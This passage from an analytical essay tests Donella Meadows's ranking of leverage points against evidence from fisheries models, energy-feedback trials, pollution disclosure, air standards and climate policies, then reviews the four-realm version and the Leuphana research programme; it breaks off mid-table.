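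Cost alone can also reverse the ranking. In a hypothetical village, water runs short on 60 days a year. A larger storage tank, which is a buffer (number 11), would cost $50,000 and prevent 10 of those days. New rules about who may draw water (number 5) would prevent 40 days but require $400,000 in legal work and negotiation. Both have a 90% chance of success. The tank would prevent an expected 0.18 days of shortage per $1,000 and the rules 0.09, so the tank has twice the expected leverage. But the option with the most expected leverage per dollar may not achieve the most in total. If the village has $400,000 and room for only one tank, the rules would prevent an expected 36 days of shortage and the tank 9.

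Conservation agencies already use a formula of this kind. *A large-scale application of project prioritization to threatened species investment* (Brazill-Boast, Williams and colleagues, 2018) describes how the state government of New South Wales in Australia ranked 368 projects, each intended to secure one species. The agency took the increase in the species' chance of having a viable population in 100 years, multiplied it by experts' estimate of the project's likelihood of success, and divided the result by the project's cost over 50 years. Costs ranged from about $17,000 to more than $23 million. A project's priority was closely related to its cost but had no significant relationship with either benefit or likelihood of success, so a ranking by effect alone would have put the projects in a different order. Securing the first 100 species on the list would cost about $483,000 a year, while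 securing all 368 would cost $9.8 million a year.

The agency's method also shows how quickly the chance of success can shrink when an action depends on several steps. For each action, experts separately estimated the chances that managers could carry it out, that it would control the threat, and that the species would respond, and the agency multiplied the three. A change of paradigm similarly requires people's beliefs to change, their government to adopt new goals, the government to write new laws, and people to obey them. If each of these four steps has an 80% chance of succeeding once the previous one has, the chance that all four succeed is 41%.

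Even with detailed estimates for every project, a project's plausible rank spanned 60 places on average, so the agency sorted the projects into five broad bands. Meadows based her twelve exact ranks on much less evidence. Murphy (2022) notes in *Leverage Is Fractal, Relative… And What Else?* that other writers have cited Meadows's article thousands of times without formally validating the order.

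Murphy also argues that leverage is relative to the person acting. A policymaker can change a system's rules much more easily than a student activist can, so the activist may do better by intervening at a weaker place within reach. The size of an effect depends mainly on the system, but the resources needed and the chance of success depend on who makes the attempt. A single ranking of the twelve places by expected leverage therefore can't be right for everyone.

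### A fishery under two kinds of rule

The claim that feedback has more leverage than parameters is easier to test, because people can model this part of the list. Suppose a fish stock of N grows by 0.4N(1 − N/1000) fish a year. A small stock grows by almost 40% a year, and growth stops at 1,000 fish, the most the water can support. Growth is greatest at 500 fish, where it is 0.4 × 500 × 0.5 = 100 fish a year, so no fishery can take more than that indefinitely.

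A manager can set a fixed quota, however many fish remain, or let boats take a fixed share of the stock. The table shows the results of each rule, starting from 1,000 fish, and the results of raising the quota or the share by the same proportion, about 22%.

| Rule | Where the stock settles | Yearly catch in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Quota of 90 | 658 | 90 |
| Quota of 110 | 0, after about 40 years | 0 |
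| 20% of the stock | 500 | 100 |
| 24.4% of the stock | about 390 | about 95 |

With a quota of 110, the boats always take more than the stock can replace. The stock falls to 500 after 20 years and disappears after about 40. Until then the catch is 110 every year, so landings alone show no sign of trouble. Real fisheries have collapsed this way. *Sustainable fishing harvest rates for fluctuating fish and invertebrate stocks* cites Mullon and colleagues' analysis of 1,519 landings records, 366 of which included a collapse. In one of the three patterns they found, landings dropped suddenly to zero after years of apparent stability.

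Under the percentage rule, the catch falls whenever the stock does. *A Logistic-Harvest Model with Allee Effect under Multiplicative Noise* (2020) gives the general result that the stock settles at K(1 − h/r), where r is the growth rate of a small stock, K its ceiling and h the share that boats take each year. The catch is greatest when h is half of r, which is 20% with these numbers. Raising the share to 24.4% therefore reduces the catch by about five fish a year but does not endanger the fishery. *Stability analysis and optimal control of the logistic equation* (2024) proves that the stock returns to its equilibrium from any starting point above zero if h is smaller than r.

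The difference also appears after a shock. If disease cuts the stock to 300, it grows by 84 fish a year. A quota of 90 takes more than that, so the last fish is gone in about twelve years. The 20% rule takes only 60, so the stock recovers.

This supports Meadows's ranking of balancing loops above parameters. As with the furnace that responds to room temperature, feedback makes the system more tolerant of mistakes. It does so even though the comparison gives the fixed quota a slight advantage, since 90 is below the maximum sustainable catch while 20% is already the share that gives the largest catch. The percentage rule still has a threshold, but a manager can double the 20% share before the stock begins to die out, whereas raising the quota of 90 by more than 11% takes more fish than the stock can replace. The percentage rule also requires someone to count the fish, and overestimating the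 stock by 22% has the same effect as raising the share to 24.4%.

The fishery fits less well with Meadows's view that critical numbers are rare. Raising the quota from 90 to 110 is a change at number 12, and it destroys the whole stock. Her exception for numbers that cross a threshold covers this case, but the mathematician Vladimir Arnold gave a reason to expect more such cases where people manage a system for maximum output. *Models matemàtics durs i models matemàtics tous* (Arnold, 1998) shows that a planner who looks for the largest possible fixed quota will choose exactly the critical value, here 100. At that quota the stock can stay at 500, but any small chance loss of fish starts a decline to zero.

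Arnold's remedy was to make the quota proportional to the stock, and he suggested that governments likewise set taxes according to the state of the economy. He stressed that the conclusion holds beyond this particular growth equation, for a wide class of populations whose growth rate per head falls as they become more crowded.

Fisheries science has moved in a similar direction. According to *Revisiting Fishery Sustainability Targets*, managers in unpredictable conditions can sustain a larger catch by maintaining a chosen stock size and taking only the surplus than by fixing the catch. This changes the goal, number 3 in the ranking, from how many fish to take to how many to keep, which leads to a different rule and a stronger balancing loop. It fits the claim that higher leverage points shape lower ones, though the fish benefit only when fishing crews follow the new rule.

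### Objections to the lever

Some critics value Meadows's twelve ideas but object to calling them leverage points. Jenal, in the newsletter essay *Stop Using Leverage Points*, argues that the lever comes from Newtonian physics and poorly describes systems that do not follow Newtonian logic. Jenal's more practical complaint draws on the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who thought that people pursuing a purpose notice only part of a loop and mistake it for a straight line of cause and effect. Jenal describes a development agency that hired a university to map systems in an African country. The researchers used the maps, which had many variables and feedback loops, to identify leverage points. To act on these, they cut out parts of the maps and redrew them as linear chains of results, which Jenal thought defeated the purpose of mapping the loops.

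In the fishery, the chain "a higher quota leads to a larger catch" is correct for 40 years under the quota of 110. But it omits the loop that ends the fishery, in which fishing reduces the stock and a smaller stock produces fewer new fish.

A social system also keeps changing while people study it, unlike the machine a lever suggests, which stands still until pushed. Leverage can disappear in the meantime. Cutting the quota from 110 back to 90 saves the fishery in year 30, when more than 342 fish remain, but only postpones the collapse in year 35. People who think of systems as living things therefore advise looking for places where change has already begun and could go further with help.

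The lever metaphor is misleading even as physics. A lever reduces the force needed to lift a stone but not the work, since a person who pushes with a tenth of the force must push ten times as far. Many of Meadows's examples work more like valves, because the energy is already in the system. Turning up a thermostat, for instance, takes little effort because the furnace supplies the heat.

Murphy objects that Meadows built the list on a theory of stocks and flows, which suits people who have a working model of their system but is harder to apply to social systems that nobody can model this way. Murphy adds that Meadows's account of the highest leverage points becomes almost spiritual and gives little idea of how to reach them.

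Meadows might have agreed with much of this. She ended the 1999 version by suggesting that power has less to do with pushing leverage points than with "strategically, profoundly, madly letting go". Jenal quotes that line as one of Meadows's two most important points. As a rule of thumb for where to look, the list can be useful even when its order is wrong. It gives a town council arguing about parking charges a reason to ask who sees the traffic data or what its transport department is trying to achieve, which the council may never have asked. But a rule of thumb doesn't give the council grounds to conclude that money spent on parking charges is wasted, since that depends on the effects, costs and chances of success in that town.

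## How Meadows's own examples have fared

Much of the list's persuasiveness comes from its examples, several of which are specific enough to check. Meadows uses Dutch electricity meters and the US register of toxic emissions to support the high rank of information flows (number 6), and air quality in Los Angeles to support the low rank of parameters (number 12).

### The meter in the front hall

Meadows reported that the Dutch houses with the electricity meter in the front hall used 30% less electricity than those with it in the basement. *Thinking in Systems* gives a fuller account and puts the difference at one third. The houses were in a suburb near Amsterdam, all of the same age and design, and occupied by similar families paying the same price for electricity. Nobody knew why some had the meter in the basement. During the energy crisis of the early 1970s, people noticed the gap and traced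 it to the position of the meter.

The story's only known source is a conversation at a 1973 conference in Kollekolle, Denmark, which Meadows mentioned in an endnote to the book. She cited no study and didn't say how many houses were involved, so the scale of the effect is unknown. The story may still be true, but if the Dutch made the discovery during the oil embargo, which began in October 1973, they had only about ten weeks to notice the difference, explain it and pass the story on.

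Four British energy suppliers ran a much larger test between 2007 and 2010, with 61,344 households. Raw and Ross (2011), in *Energy Demand Research Project*, found that a smart meter combined with an in-home display typically saved around 3%. For electricity, the display mattered more than the meter, and its effect lasted to the end of the trials. Displays clipped on to ordinary meters are closer to the Dutch story, because they only make existing consumption visible. One supplier found that they saved about 1%, and the other trials detected no effect.

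Savings also depended on how the information was delivered. Scottish Power presented its new meters as routine replacements and saw no benefit from adding a display. EDF sent its customers a few short tips at a time, along with clear charts of their past use, and their electricity consumption fell by 2.3% in the first year and 4.0% in the second. An alarm that sounded when consumption was high saved nothing and annoyed people. These results fit Meadows's remark that information has to arrive in a compelling form, though even the versions that worked saved far less than 30%.

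Larger savings appear mostly in weaker studies. Delmas, Fischlein and Asensio (2013), in *Information strategies and energy conservation behavior*, pooled 156 field trials of many kinds of energy information, with more than half a million participants, and found an average saving of 7.4%. The saving was 2% in the most rigorous trials, which had a control group and adjusted for the weather and the type of household.

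Volunteering probably explains part of the difference, since people who sign up for an energy trial may already want to use less. In the Netherlands, Hemmes and Papyrakis studied a one-month test in which customers of the utility Greenchoice could upload their meter readings and get feedback. Customers who chose to take part used 6 to 7 percentage points less electricity than those who did not. In *Setting a standard for electricity pilot studies*, Davis, Krishnamurti and colleagues reviewed 32 North American studies of displays, variable prices and automatic controls. After they adjusted the results for volunteering and dropouts, using estimates of bias from medical trials, the effects were often less than half of those reported.

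Savings may also fade. Edwards (2010), in *Home energy monitors may not cut electricity use*, describes Dutch research in which households did not sustain their early savings. British evidence is more encouraging on electricity. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Energy supplier review of smart meter energy consumption impacts* examined suppliers' comparisons of customers with smart and traditional meters. Spencer Jones (2023), in *Smart meters deliver larger savings than expected in GB*, reports that the review's combined estimate from seven studies was a saving of 3.43% for electricity and 2.97% for gas. However, Gornall and Mancey, in *Monitoring smart meter energy savings using NEED*, found gas savings of only 0.9% to 2.2% in the third year after installation, with signs of decline in some groups.

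Making electricity use visible therefore has roughly a tenth of the effect reported in the story. Displays can still be worth having because they are cheap. For a household that uses 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year at 25 pence each, a 3% saving is worth £22.50 a year, so a £25 display pays for itself in a little over thirteen months. The effect is small, but the good return makes it leverage in the sense of effect per unit of effort.

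In a column about her new hybrid car, Meadows (2000) wrote that three weeks of watching its mileage meter had changed forty years of driving habits. She suspected that well-placed feedback was all it would take "to change the world", and her institute was sponsoring a contest to design a household meter beautiful enough for the living room. The car's meter responded at once to her own foot on the pedal. It is much harder to see which action changed the reading on a household display, because it adds up the energy used by the fridge, the lights and everyone else's showers.

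### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1986 the US Congress required factories to report the toxic chemicals they released, and the Environmental Protection Agency began publishing the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. Meadows stressed that the law required disclosure but set no limits on emissions. She reported that emissions had fallen 40% by 1990. One chemical company cut its emissions by 90% to get off a list of top polluters.

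There is good evidence that publicity put pressure on companies. Hamilton (1995) found in *Pollution as News* that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen (1997) found in *Information as Regulation* that the companies whose share prices fell the most went on to reduce their emissions more than others in their industries.

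How much pollution fell is harder to establish. Companies could estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and had to report a chemical only if they handled more than a set amount of it. Suppose a factory uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent a year, just above a threshold of 10,000, and releases a fifth of it, or 2,100 pounds. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, its actual release falls by 6%, to 1,980 pounds, but the release recorded in the inventory falls to zero.

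Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this effect could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. If the same share applied to Meadows's national figure, which it may not, the true reduction would be 24% instead of 40%. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always appear in the readings.

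Even a 24% cut would be impressive for a law that set no limits. But nobody had collected comparable figures before the law, and it applied nationwide, so there is no earlier trend or unaffected group of factories to compare with. Companies also had other reasons to cut emissions, including the stricter air pollution law Congress passed in 1990. The inventory probably did reduce emissions, and it has held up better than Meadows's other example of information, but the 40% figure does not measure the effect of disclosure.

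### Air standards in Los Angeles

To show how little changing parameters achieves, Meadows wrote that after decades of the world's strictest standards, Los Angeles air was "less dirty, but it isn't clean". The region still fails the federal standard for ozone, the main ingredient of its smog, but her description omits how much the air improved.

*Multiyear trends in volatile organic compounds in Los Angeles* (Warneke and colleagues, 2012) found that the concentration of these compounds, which come largely from vehicles and help form ozone, fell by a factor of about 50 between 1960 and 2010, while sales of motor fuel roughly tripled. *Association of Improved Air Quality with Lung Development in Children* (Gauderman and colleagues, 2015) followed three groups of children in southern California as the air became cleaner. The share with abnormally weak lung function at 15 was 7.9% in the group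 studied from 1994 to 1998 and 3.6% in the 2007 to 2011 group. This was not an experiment, but lung function improved most where the air had improved most.

The EPA calculates that combined US emissions of six common pollutants fell by 78% between 1970 and 2020, while the economy more than tripled. Some of that fall would have happened without regulation, as industries moved or modernised. In *Air Quality, Infant Mortality, and the Clean Air Act of 1970*, Chay and Greenstone (2003) isolated part of the law's effect by comparing counties that exceeded the new federal limit on particle pollution, and so faced stricter rules, with counties that met it. Pollution fell further in the counties with stricter rules, and Chay and Greenstone estimated that 1,300 fewer infants died in 1972 as a result.

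Meadows judged the Dutch meters by how far consumption fell from where it started, but the Los Angeles standards by how far the air still was from clean. If both are judged by change from the starting point, the standards achieved far more than the meters. A home that uses 3% less electricity has also made very little progress if it is judged, like the Los Angeles air, by how far it still has to go.

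A defender of the ranking could argue that the standards worked because they did more than adjust a number. The federal law of 1970 required a 90% cut in the main pollutants from new cars, which existing engines could not meet, so manufacturers turned to the catalytic converter. A 5% cut might have required only minor tuning. The size of a change to a parameter evidently matters as much as the fact that it is a parameter. This argument resembles Meadows's own exception for parameters that cross a critical threshold, but she named standards as typical parameters and chose Los Angeles to illustrate their weakness.

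### Prices and 1,500 climate policies

Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) provide a broader test in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*. They examined about 1,500 policies in 41 countries that together produced 81% of the world's emissions in 2019. They first searched for sudden falls in carbon dioxide emissions from buildings, electricity, industry and transport, relative to the levels predicted from a control group of countries. Then they checked which policies governments had adopted or tightened within two years of each fall. Most evaluations work in the opposite direction, starting with a policy and estimating its effects.

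They found 69 large falls, averaging 19.4%, and matched 63 of them to at least one policy. About 70% of the matched falls coincided with two or more policies. Most kinds of policy had larger effects in combination. For instance, bans and phase-outs in buildings coincided with a fall of about 32% when combined with other policies and about 13% alone.

Taxation was the only kind of policy whose effect was about as large alone as in combination, or larger, in all four sectors. The category included carbon taxes, fuel taxes and emissions trading, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of permits to pollute. Labels that tell buyers how much energy a car or an appliance uses appeared only in combinations. This is the reverse of what Meadows's ranking predicts, because taxes are her standard example of a parameter and labels are an information flow.

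These policies match the twelve places only loosely, however, because a tax can act at several of them. Cutting fossil fuel subsidies also changes a price, and it appeared only in combination with other policies. Stechemesser and colleagues also cannot tell whether one policy in a mix caused most of the fall in emissions. Earlier research attributed most of the fall in emissions from British power stations to a minimum carbon price introduced in 2013. Stechemesser and colleagues found that the same fall, in 2015 and 2016, also coincided with support for renewables, tighter air pollution standards and the announcement that coal power would end.

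Pricing alone accounted for 43% of the successes in the industry of developed economies but none in the electricity sector of developing economies, where about 13% of the policies were pricing policies. The OECD's *What works* (2025) attributes this partly to prices that were too low, which is plausible, since it is hard to tell how strong a parameter is from a small change in it. But the study's percentages imply that this group had only three successes, too few to show that prices fail there. If each had a 13% chance of being a pricing policy, the chance that none of them was would be 0.87³, or about 66%.

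Another limitation is that the method could detect only falls in emissions above a minimum of 4.5% to 13%, so it would miss a policy that reliably cut them by 3%. The percentages also describe which policies were behind the successes, not how often each policy succeeds. A government choosing between a tax and a ban would want to know how often each one succeeds.

The final calculation gives some support to Meadows's pessimism about familiar policies. If all 41 countries repeated the average success once in every sector before 2030, they would close 26% of the gap between projected emissions and those consistent with the Paris climate agreement. As in Los Angeles, the effect would be large compared with the starting point but still well short of the goal.

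### Subsidised housing

Meadows also endorsed Forrester's claim that a city, including its poor, does better with less subsidised low-income housing, and pointed out that cities had since begun tearing such projects down. The demolitions show only that officials changed their minds. Some evidence does support her. Chyn (2018), in *Moved to Opportunity*, compared children whose public housing in Chicago was demolished with children in nearby buildings that stayed up. As adults, the displaced children were 9% more likely to have a job and earned 16% more. But their families had moved with housing vouchers, which are also a subsidy, so the harm seems to have come from crowding poor families together in bad buildings. Diamond and McQuade (2019), in *Who Wants Affordable Housing in Their Backyard?*, studied newer subsidised developments and found that in low-income areas they raised nearby house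 prices by 6.5% and reduced crime. In richer areas with few minority residents, prices fell by 2.5%. Neither study tests Forrester's argument about land for employers, but together they count against a general rule that less subsidised housing is better, since the effects depend on what is built and where.

### How well rank predicted effect

In these cases, a leverage point's rank on Meadows's list was a poor guide to the size of its effect. Better information saved a few per cent of household electricity and may have cut toxic emissions by a quarter. Changes to standards and taxes, which rank several positions lower, produced some of the largest reductions.

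The best evidence for the ranking comes from the British energy trials, where suppliers tested both payments and information on similar households. Three trials offered customers money to use less energy, but only one recorded any reduction, and only for short periods. Raw and Ross thought that people's awareness of being in a trial was enough to explain it. Displays with smart meters did better, as Meadows would have expected. Delmas and colleagues also found that financial incentives and information about costs were associated with a relative increase in energy use, though they noted that the sums in such experiments are often small. Meadows's list counts both a few pounds for a household and a carbon tax on a steelworks as parameters, and doesn't distinguish between them.

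A few cases are enough to refute a strict ranking but not to establish a better one. Meadows picked her examples to illustrate points, so they are not a fair sample of interventions at any place on her list. The outcomes are also measured in different units, and there is no obvious way to compare a 3% saving of electricity with a given improvement in children's lungs. None of the cases compares costs across places, and none tests goals or paradigms, about which Meadows makes her largest claims.

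The ranking is also easy to defend after the fact, because people can classify an intervention to fit its result. They can call an air standard a rule once they know it worked, or a label a weak balancing loop once they know it failed. A fair test would require people to assign each intervention to one of the twelve places before they knew the result.

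## Deep and shallow leverage: the four-realm version

People can argue at length about which of Meadows's twelve leverage points an intervention belongs to. In *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*, Abson, Fischer and colleagues (2017) kept her order but grouped the points into four realms of three points each: parameters, feedbacks, design and intent. They called the first two realms shallow and the last two deep. In their view, most efforts to make societies sustainable act at shallow points, where it is easy to intervene but hard to transform anything.

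*Using a leverage points perspective to compare social-ecological systems* (Fischer, Abson and colleagues, 2022) gives a farming example for each of the twelve places to intervene. The table includes one of these examples for each realm.

| Realm | Meadows's places | What it covers | Example from farming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (shallow) | 12 numbers, 11 buffers, 10 physical structure | Measurable, fairly mechanical features that policy makers usually adjust | How much fertiliser farmers use |
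| Feedbacks (shallow) | 9 delays, 8 balancing loops, 7 reinforcing loops | Interactions within the system that drive its behaviour | How far poverty speeds up population growth, which may cause more poverty |
| Design (deep) | 6 information flows, 5 rules, 4 self-organisation | Institutions and social structures that manage feedbacks and parameters | Farmers' ability to organise the use of a shared pasture |
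| Intent (deep) | 3 goals, 2 paradigm, 1 transcending paradigms | Values, goals and world views that give the system its direction | Whether farming aims at exports or at the country's control over its own food |

Meadows used "parameter" only for number 12 on her list, but the realm of parameters also includes reservoirs and road networks. Abson and colleagues used "realms of leverage" for three areas of research, described below, while Fischer and colleagues use it for the four groups in the table.

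### What the grouping gains and loses

Four categories are easier to use than twelve. Fischer and colleagues took more than 60 publications on rural landscapes in Australia, Romania and Ethiopia and condensed the findings into single sentences (for example, that specialised woodland birds need large patches of trees). They sorted the sentences by realm and compared the three countries. With only four realms, they did not have to decide whether a finding concerned a buffer or the physical structure around it, a distinction that Meadows drew differently in 1997 and 1999.

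Grouping the places into four realms, however, keeps most of the original ranking. Twelve ranks imply 66 claims that one place is stronger than another, one for each pair. If the order of the realms applies to every place within them, grouping removes only the 12 claims about pairs in the same realm and keeps the other 54.

Grouping also hides differences that matter in practice. *How do local authority plans to tackle obesity reflect systems thinking?* explains its choice of Meadows's longer list over two other condensed versions. One of these combines physical structures, relationships and information flows into a single level, "system structure", although they probably need different kinds of intervention. The realm of parameters has the same problem, because a government can change a tax rate in one budget but needs decades to rebuild a road network.

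Some interventions are also hard to place, and with only four realms, a small disagreement about where one belongs can move it from shallow to deep. An in-home energy display gives a household information it lacked, so it counts as an information flow, which is part of design and therefore deep. But it also acts as the detector in a balancing loop, which is part of feedbacks and therefore shallow. If the display is deep, it ranks above a carbon tax, though it saves only about 3% of a household's electricity. Abson and colleagues give a better understanding of the effects of climate change as an example of a change in feedbacks, but it could equally be an information flow.

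A varied landscape is hard to place for another reason. Riechers, Pătru-Dușe and Balázsi (2021), in *Leverage points to foster human–nature connectedness in cultural landscapes*, recommend maintaining the variety of farmed landscapes. This variety depends on material things, such as how much land goes to each use, which suggests the realm of parameters. They still call variety a deep leverage point because it influences so many of the ways people relate to nature. "Deep" here describes how far the effects reach, whereas in the table it describes where someone intervenes. If researchers call anything with far-reaching effects deep, the claim that deep interventions have far-reaching effects becomes true by definition, and no case could count against it.

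### Does intent shape everything below it?

Abson and colleagues also claim that intent shapes design, that design determines the character and strength of feedbacks, and that all three together shape which parameters people can adjust. This nesting claim is the main reason for thinking that shallow interventions will fail if nothing deeper changes.

Fischer and colleagues illustrate it with European farm policy. The EU has added wildlife measures to its Common Agricultural Policy, but critics say these do not go far enough to halt species loss. Fischer and colleagues blame the policy's design, which favours large-scale industrial farming, and trace that design to the "green revolution" paradigm, in which the purpose of farming is to produce more. Their explanation is plausible, but the measures may just have been too small. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the same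 measures under different policy designs.

The nesting claim is therefore not yet a causal finding, and Abson and colleagues did not present it as one. They left open, for further research, how and how much deeper characteristics shape shallower ones. Fischer and colleagues likewise describe the greater influence of deeper realms as a hypothesis.

Part of the claim is true by definition. *Transformative potential of digital systems for promoting human-wildlife coexistence* reproduces Abson and colleagues' definition of design as "the social structures and institutions that manage feedbacks and parameters". An institution that managed neither would not count as design. Meadows similarly defined a paradigm as the mindset from which a system's goals and rules arise.

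A reformer can't use definitions like these to predict what will happen. Suppose a campaign convinces most people in a city that streets are not naturally for cars, but the city keeps building roads. Although the campaign has failed, a defender of the claim could still say that the roads arose from some other belief, such as that a growing economy needs more traffic.

The rest is an assumption about causes, which some authors state more strongly than others. Fischer and colleagues write that deeper characteristics constrain changes to shallower ones, without ruling out influence in the other direction. Riechers (2023), in *Leverage points to foster human-nature relations for sustainability transformation*, makes the stronger claim that changing design and intent "automatically influences" feedbacks and parameters.

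New York's speed limits count against the stronger version. The state changed the design when it let the city set lower limits, but more than two years later the city had made little use of this power. Lifting the legal constraint did not automatically change the limits.

The three rural landscapes also fit the weaker version better. Fischer and colleagues found that similar goals, centred on production, drove all of them, from large intensive farms in Australia to traditional smallholdings in Ethiopia. If such different farms can share similar goals, there must be a great deal that intent doesn't determine. The comparison isn't an independent test, though, because the researchers were sorting findings from their own earlier projects and, as they acknowledge, had to use their judgement.

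### When the shallow change comes first

In Dötlingen, a rural municipality in Lower Saxony, the share of land used for intensive maize nearly doubled in twenty years. Riechers and colleagues associate the landscape's rapid change with EU farm subsidies and German renewable energy subsidies, which can favour maize because biogas plants run on it. Their interviews in Germany and Romania suggest that intensive farming can alienate people from a landscape they had thought of as theirs. In Dötlingen, then, a change in parameters (the subsidies) seems to have preceded a change in intent (how people value nature). The evidence for this order is limited, since the researchers interviewed 17 people there and asked them to look back over two decades.

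Bispingen, also in Lower Saxony, fits the nesting claim better. It lies partly inside a nature park, where environmental laws restrict intensive farming and large building projects, and its landscape has changed more slowly. Farmland covers 30% of Bispingen and 65% of Dötlingen. The laws probably explain some of this difference, though heathland may also be less attractive to farmers.

Dötlingen's subsidies came from a goal, such as producing more renewable energy, as a defender of nesting could point out. But that goal also had causes, including measurements of a warming climate. When causes run in loops, the realm that seems to come first depends on where the account starts. Abson and colleagues accept that changes in parameters or feedbacks may shift people's mindsets and eventually alter a system's intent. Later research on "chains of leverage" traces such sequences across several depths.

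### The research programme at Leuphana

The 2017 paper appeared during a larger project on leverage points at Leuphana, which ran from April 2015 to March 2021. The project involved about 20 researchers, focused on food and energy, and did much of its fieldwork in Lower Saxony and in Transylvania, Romania. Abson and colleagues summed up its three areas of research as reconnecting (people with nature), restructuring (institutions) and rethinking (knowledge).

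Research on reconnecting started from the idea that the way people experience and value nature shapes the goals of the systems they live in. The researchers distinguished five kinds of connection: material, experiential, cognitive, emotional and philosophical. Someone who heats a house with local wood has a material connection, and someone who walks in the forest has an experiential one. Abson and colleagues wanted to know which kinds have the most potential to transform a system, and how they influence one another.

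Institutions tend to reinforce themselves and resist change. Abson and colleagues suggested four ways to change them: using a crisis as an opportunity to learn, deliberately destabilising an institution, studying how institutions have failed elsewhere, and managing an institution's decline so that useful knowledge and contacts survive. In the third area, knowledge, they wanted researchers to work on solutions as well as problems, learn from people outside universities, and be explicit about values.

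The team chose these three areas, which do not follow from Meadows's list. Someone could just as well apply the four realms to taxation or housing.

Riechers and colleagues drew on 73 interviews in four landscapes, two in each region. In a fifth, Pogány-havas in Transylvania, researchers surveyed 379 people about their attachment to the place and their attitudes to saving energy. *Three principles for co-designing sustainability intervention strategies* describes a more practical approach in southern Transylvania, where researchers drew on the experience of local people already working for change to identify what helped them, what held them back and where leverage might lie. These people know things that outsiders can't, but they may also tend to see the most leverage in the work they already do.

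In February 2019 more than 500 researchers and practitioners came to Leuphana for a conference on leverage points. The following month, Fischer and Riechers (2019), in *A Leverage Points Perspective on Sustainability*, set out four advantages of studying systems in this way:

1. It can join causal explanations of change with explanations based on human purposes.
2. It draws attention to deep leverage points, where intervening is difficult but likely to transform a system.
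3. It allows researchers to study how shallow and deep changes affect each other.
4. It can serve as a "boundary object", a shared starting point for people from different disciplines and from outside universities.

The first of these is the most ambitious. Riechers, Loos and colleagues (2021), in *Key advantages of the leverage points perspective to shape human-nature relations*, explain that in causal research change arises from variables influencing one another, while in purpose-based or "teleological" research it arises from what people intend. A room may be warm because the furnace ran until the room reached the set temperature, or because the owner wanted it at 20°C. The two explanations are compatible, since the owner's goal is one of the numbers in the equation for the furnace.

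A society has many goals, and people disagree about them. No equation links a shared goal, such as cleaner rivers, to a change in what a factory discharges. Riechers, Loos and their co-authors suggest connecting explanations based on causes with those based on purposes by having people envision a future they want. This brings purposes into the research, but someone still has to work out what would cause that future.

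The second advantage holds only if the ranking is right, which is in dispute. On the third, Fischer and Riechers write that a superficial intervention sometimes prepares the way for a deeper one, and that sometimes the deeper change has to come first. Both probably happen, but a planner would need to know in advance which to expect.

### Too cautious, or too loose?

Davelaar, an independent sustainability researcher, objected in 2021 that the Leuphana programme was not bold enough to achieve its intended transformation. Davelaar argued that design and intent are categories too broad to highlight the strongest leverage points, which are paradigms and what lies beyond them. The programme would therefore miss what Davelaar considers the single root cause of unsustainability, which is how people think about themselves and the world.

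Davelaar has a point about the categories, because intent combines goals and beliefs, which can change separately. An electricity company could change its goal from selling more power to helping customers waste less, without anyone there changing their beliefs about economic growth. But the objection relies on the top of Meadows's ranking being correct, and the evidence for the ranking is weakest there. Davelaar also assumes a single root cause, which a system made of loops may not have.

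Davelaar's article was one of 13 in a special issue that grew out of the conference. The issue's editors acknowledged that the authors used "lever", "intervention", "leverage point" and "system" in conflicting ways, so that what one called a leverage point another called a system or an intervention. They saw this variety as a sign of how much the idea could contribute, and offered nine questions to help researchers make their assumptions explicit. In simplified form, these are:

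1. What is the system, and what are its paradigm, design, processes and materials?
2. What view of the problem, and which norms, lie behind this description of it?
3. Which other systems contain it or connect to it?
4. Which of its properties does the intervention target?
5. What else does the intervention affect, indirectly, later or elsewhere?
6. How does it work in connected systems?
7. Where is the researcher in the system?
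8. Which boundary objects does the system contain?
9. How does the researcher act, and what values does that bring in?

The editors' reply is reasonable when it comes to conversation between disciplines. One article in the issue is about a cemetery that is part of several systems and poses different problems for different people. A single definition imposed at the start might have hidden that.

Variety is a bigger problem when researchers want to combine their results. Suppose someone stops eating meat after a change of heart. This is a deep change if the system is that person, because their intent has changed, but a shallow one if the system is the national food supply, because a tiny fall in demand is only a change in a parameter. The first and fourth questions help because researchers have to say which system they mean when answering them, but two researchers can answer carefully and still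 put the same event at opposite ends of the scale.

Even within one study, an intervention may not have a single depth. Dorninger, Abson and colleagues sorted interventions in food and energy research by depth in their review *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*, which shares its main title with the 2017 paper, and had to let one intervention count at several places. Any count of shallow and deep interventions therefore depends partly on where researchers draw the system's boundaries and how they treat interventions that fit more than one realm.

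## Do most interventions target shallow points?

In the 1997 article, Meadows guessed that 95% of people's attention goes to numbers, the weakest place on the list. In the 1999 version, she raised the figure from 90 to 95 to 99% in one sentence. She hadn't measured anything, but later research on leverage points took up the idea that people put most of their effort where it achieves least. Researchers have tested where effort goes to some extent, mostly by counting, but have hardly tested what it achieves there.

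### 301 papers on food and energy

Dorninger and colleagues published the most detailed count in 2020, as part of the Leuphana project. They searched two databases for empirical papers in English on food or energy systems that mentioned sustainability and some kind of change or intervention. The search returned 1,906 papers. They kept 433 after reading the titles and abstracts, and 301 after reading the full texts, of which 129 were about food and 172 about energy. A paper qualified only if it described a deliberate action to make the system more sustainable, whether someone had carried it out or the researchers were only proposing it.

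The reviewers coded each paper on 16 items, such as how it framed the problem, what methods it used and who would carry out the intervention. They also assigned each intervention to Meadows's places to intervene and to the four realms (parameters, feedbacks, design and intent). One intervention could count in several realms, so the percentages are shares of all entries.

| Realm | Depth | Share of entries |
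|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Shallow | 41% |
| Feedbacks | Shallow | 17% |
| Design | Deep | 37% |
| Intent | Deep | 5% |

Parameters received the most entries, but their 41% share was far below the 99% Meadows guessed. Her guess covered only number 12, whereas this realm also includes buffers and physical structure, so the comparable figure is at most 41%. The two shallow realms together make up 58%, a majority but not an overwhelming one. Design, a deep realm, received more than twice as many entries as feedbacks, a shallow one, so researchers did not simply prefer shallow places to deep ones.

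Dorninger and colleagues then grouped the papers statistically by subject, method and discipline. They left the leverage points out of this step so they could check afterwards whether a paper's approach predicted the depth of its intervention.

| Approach | Papers | Typical subject | Where the interventions acted |
|---|---|---|---|
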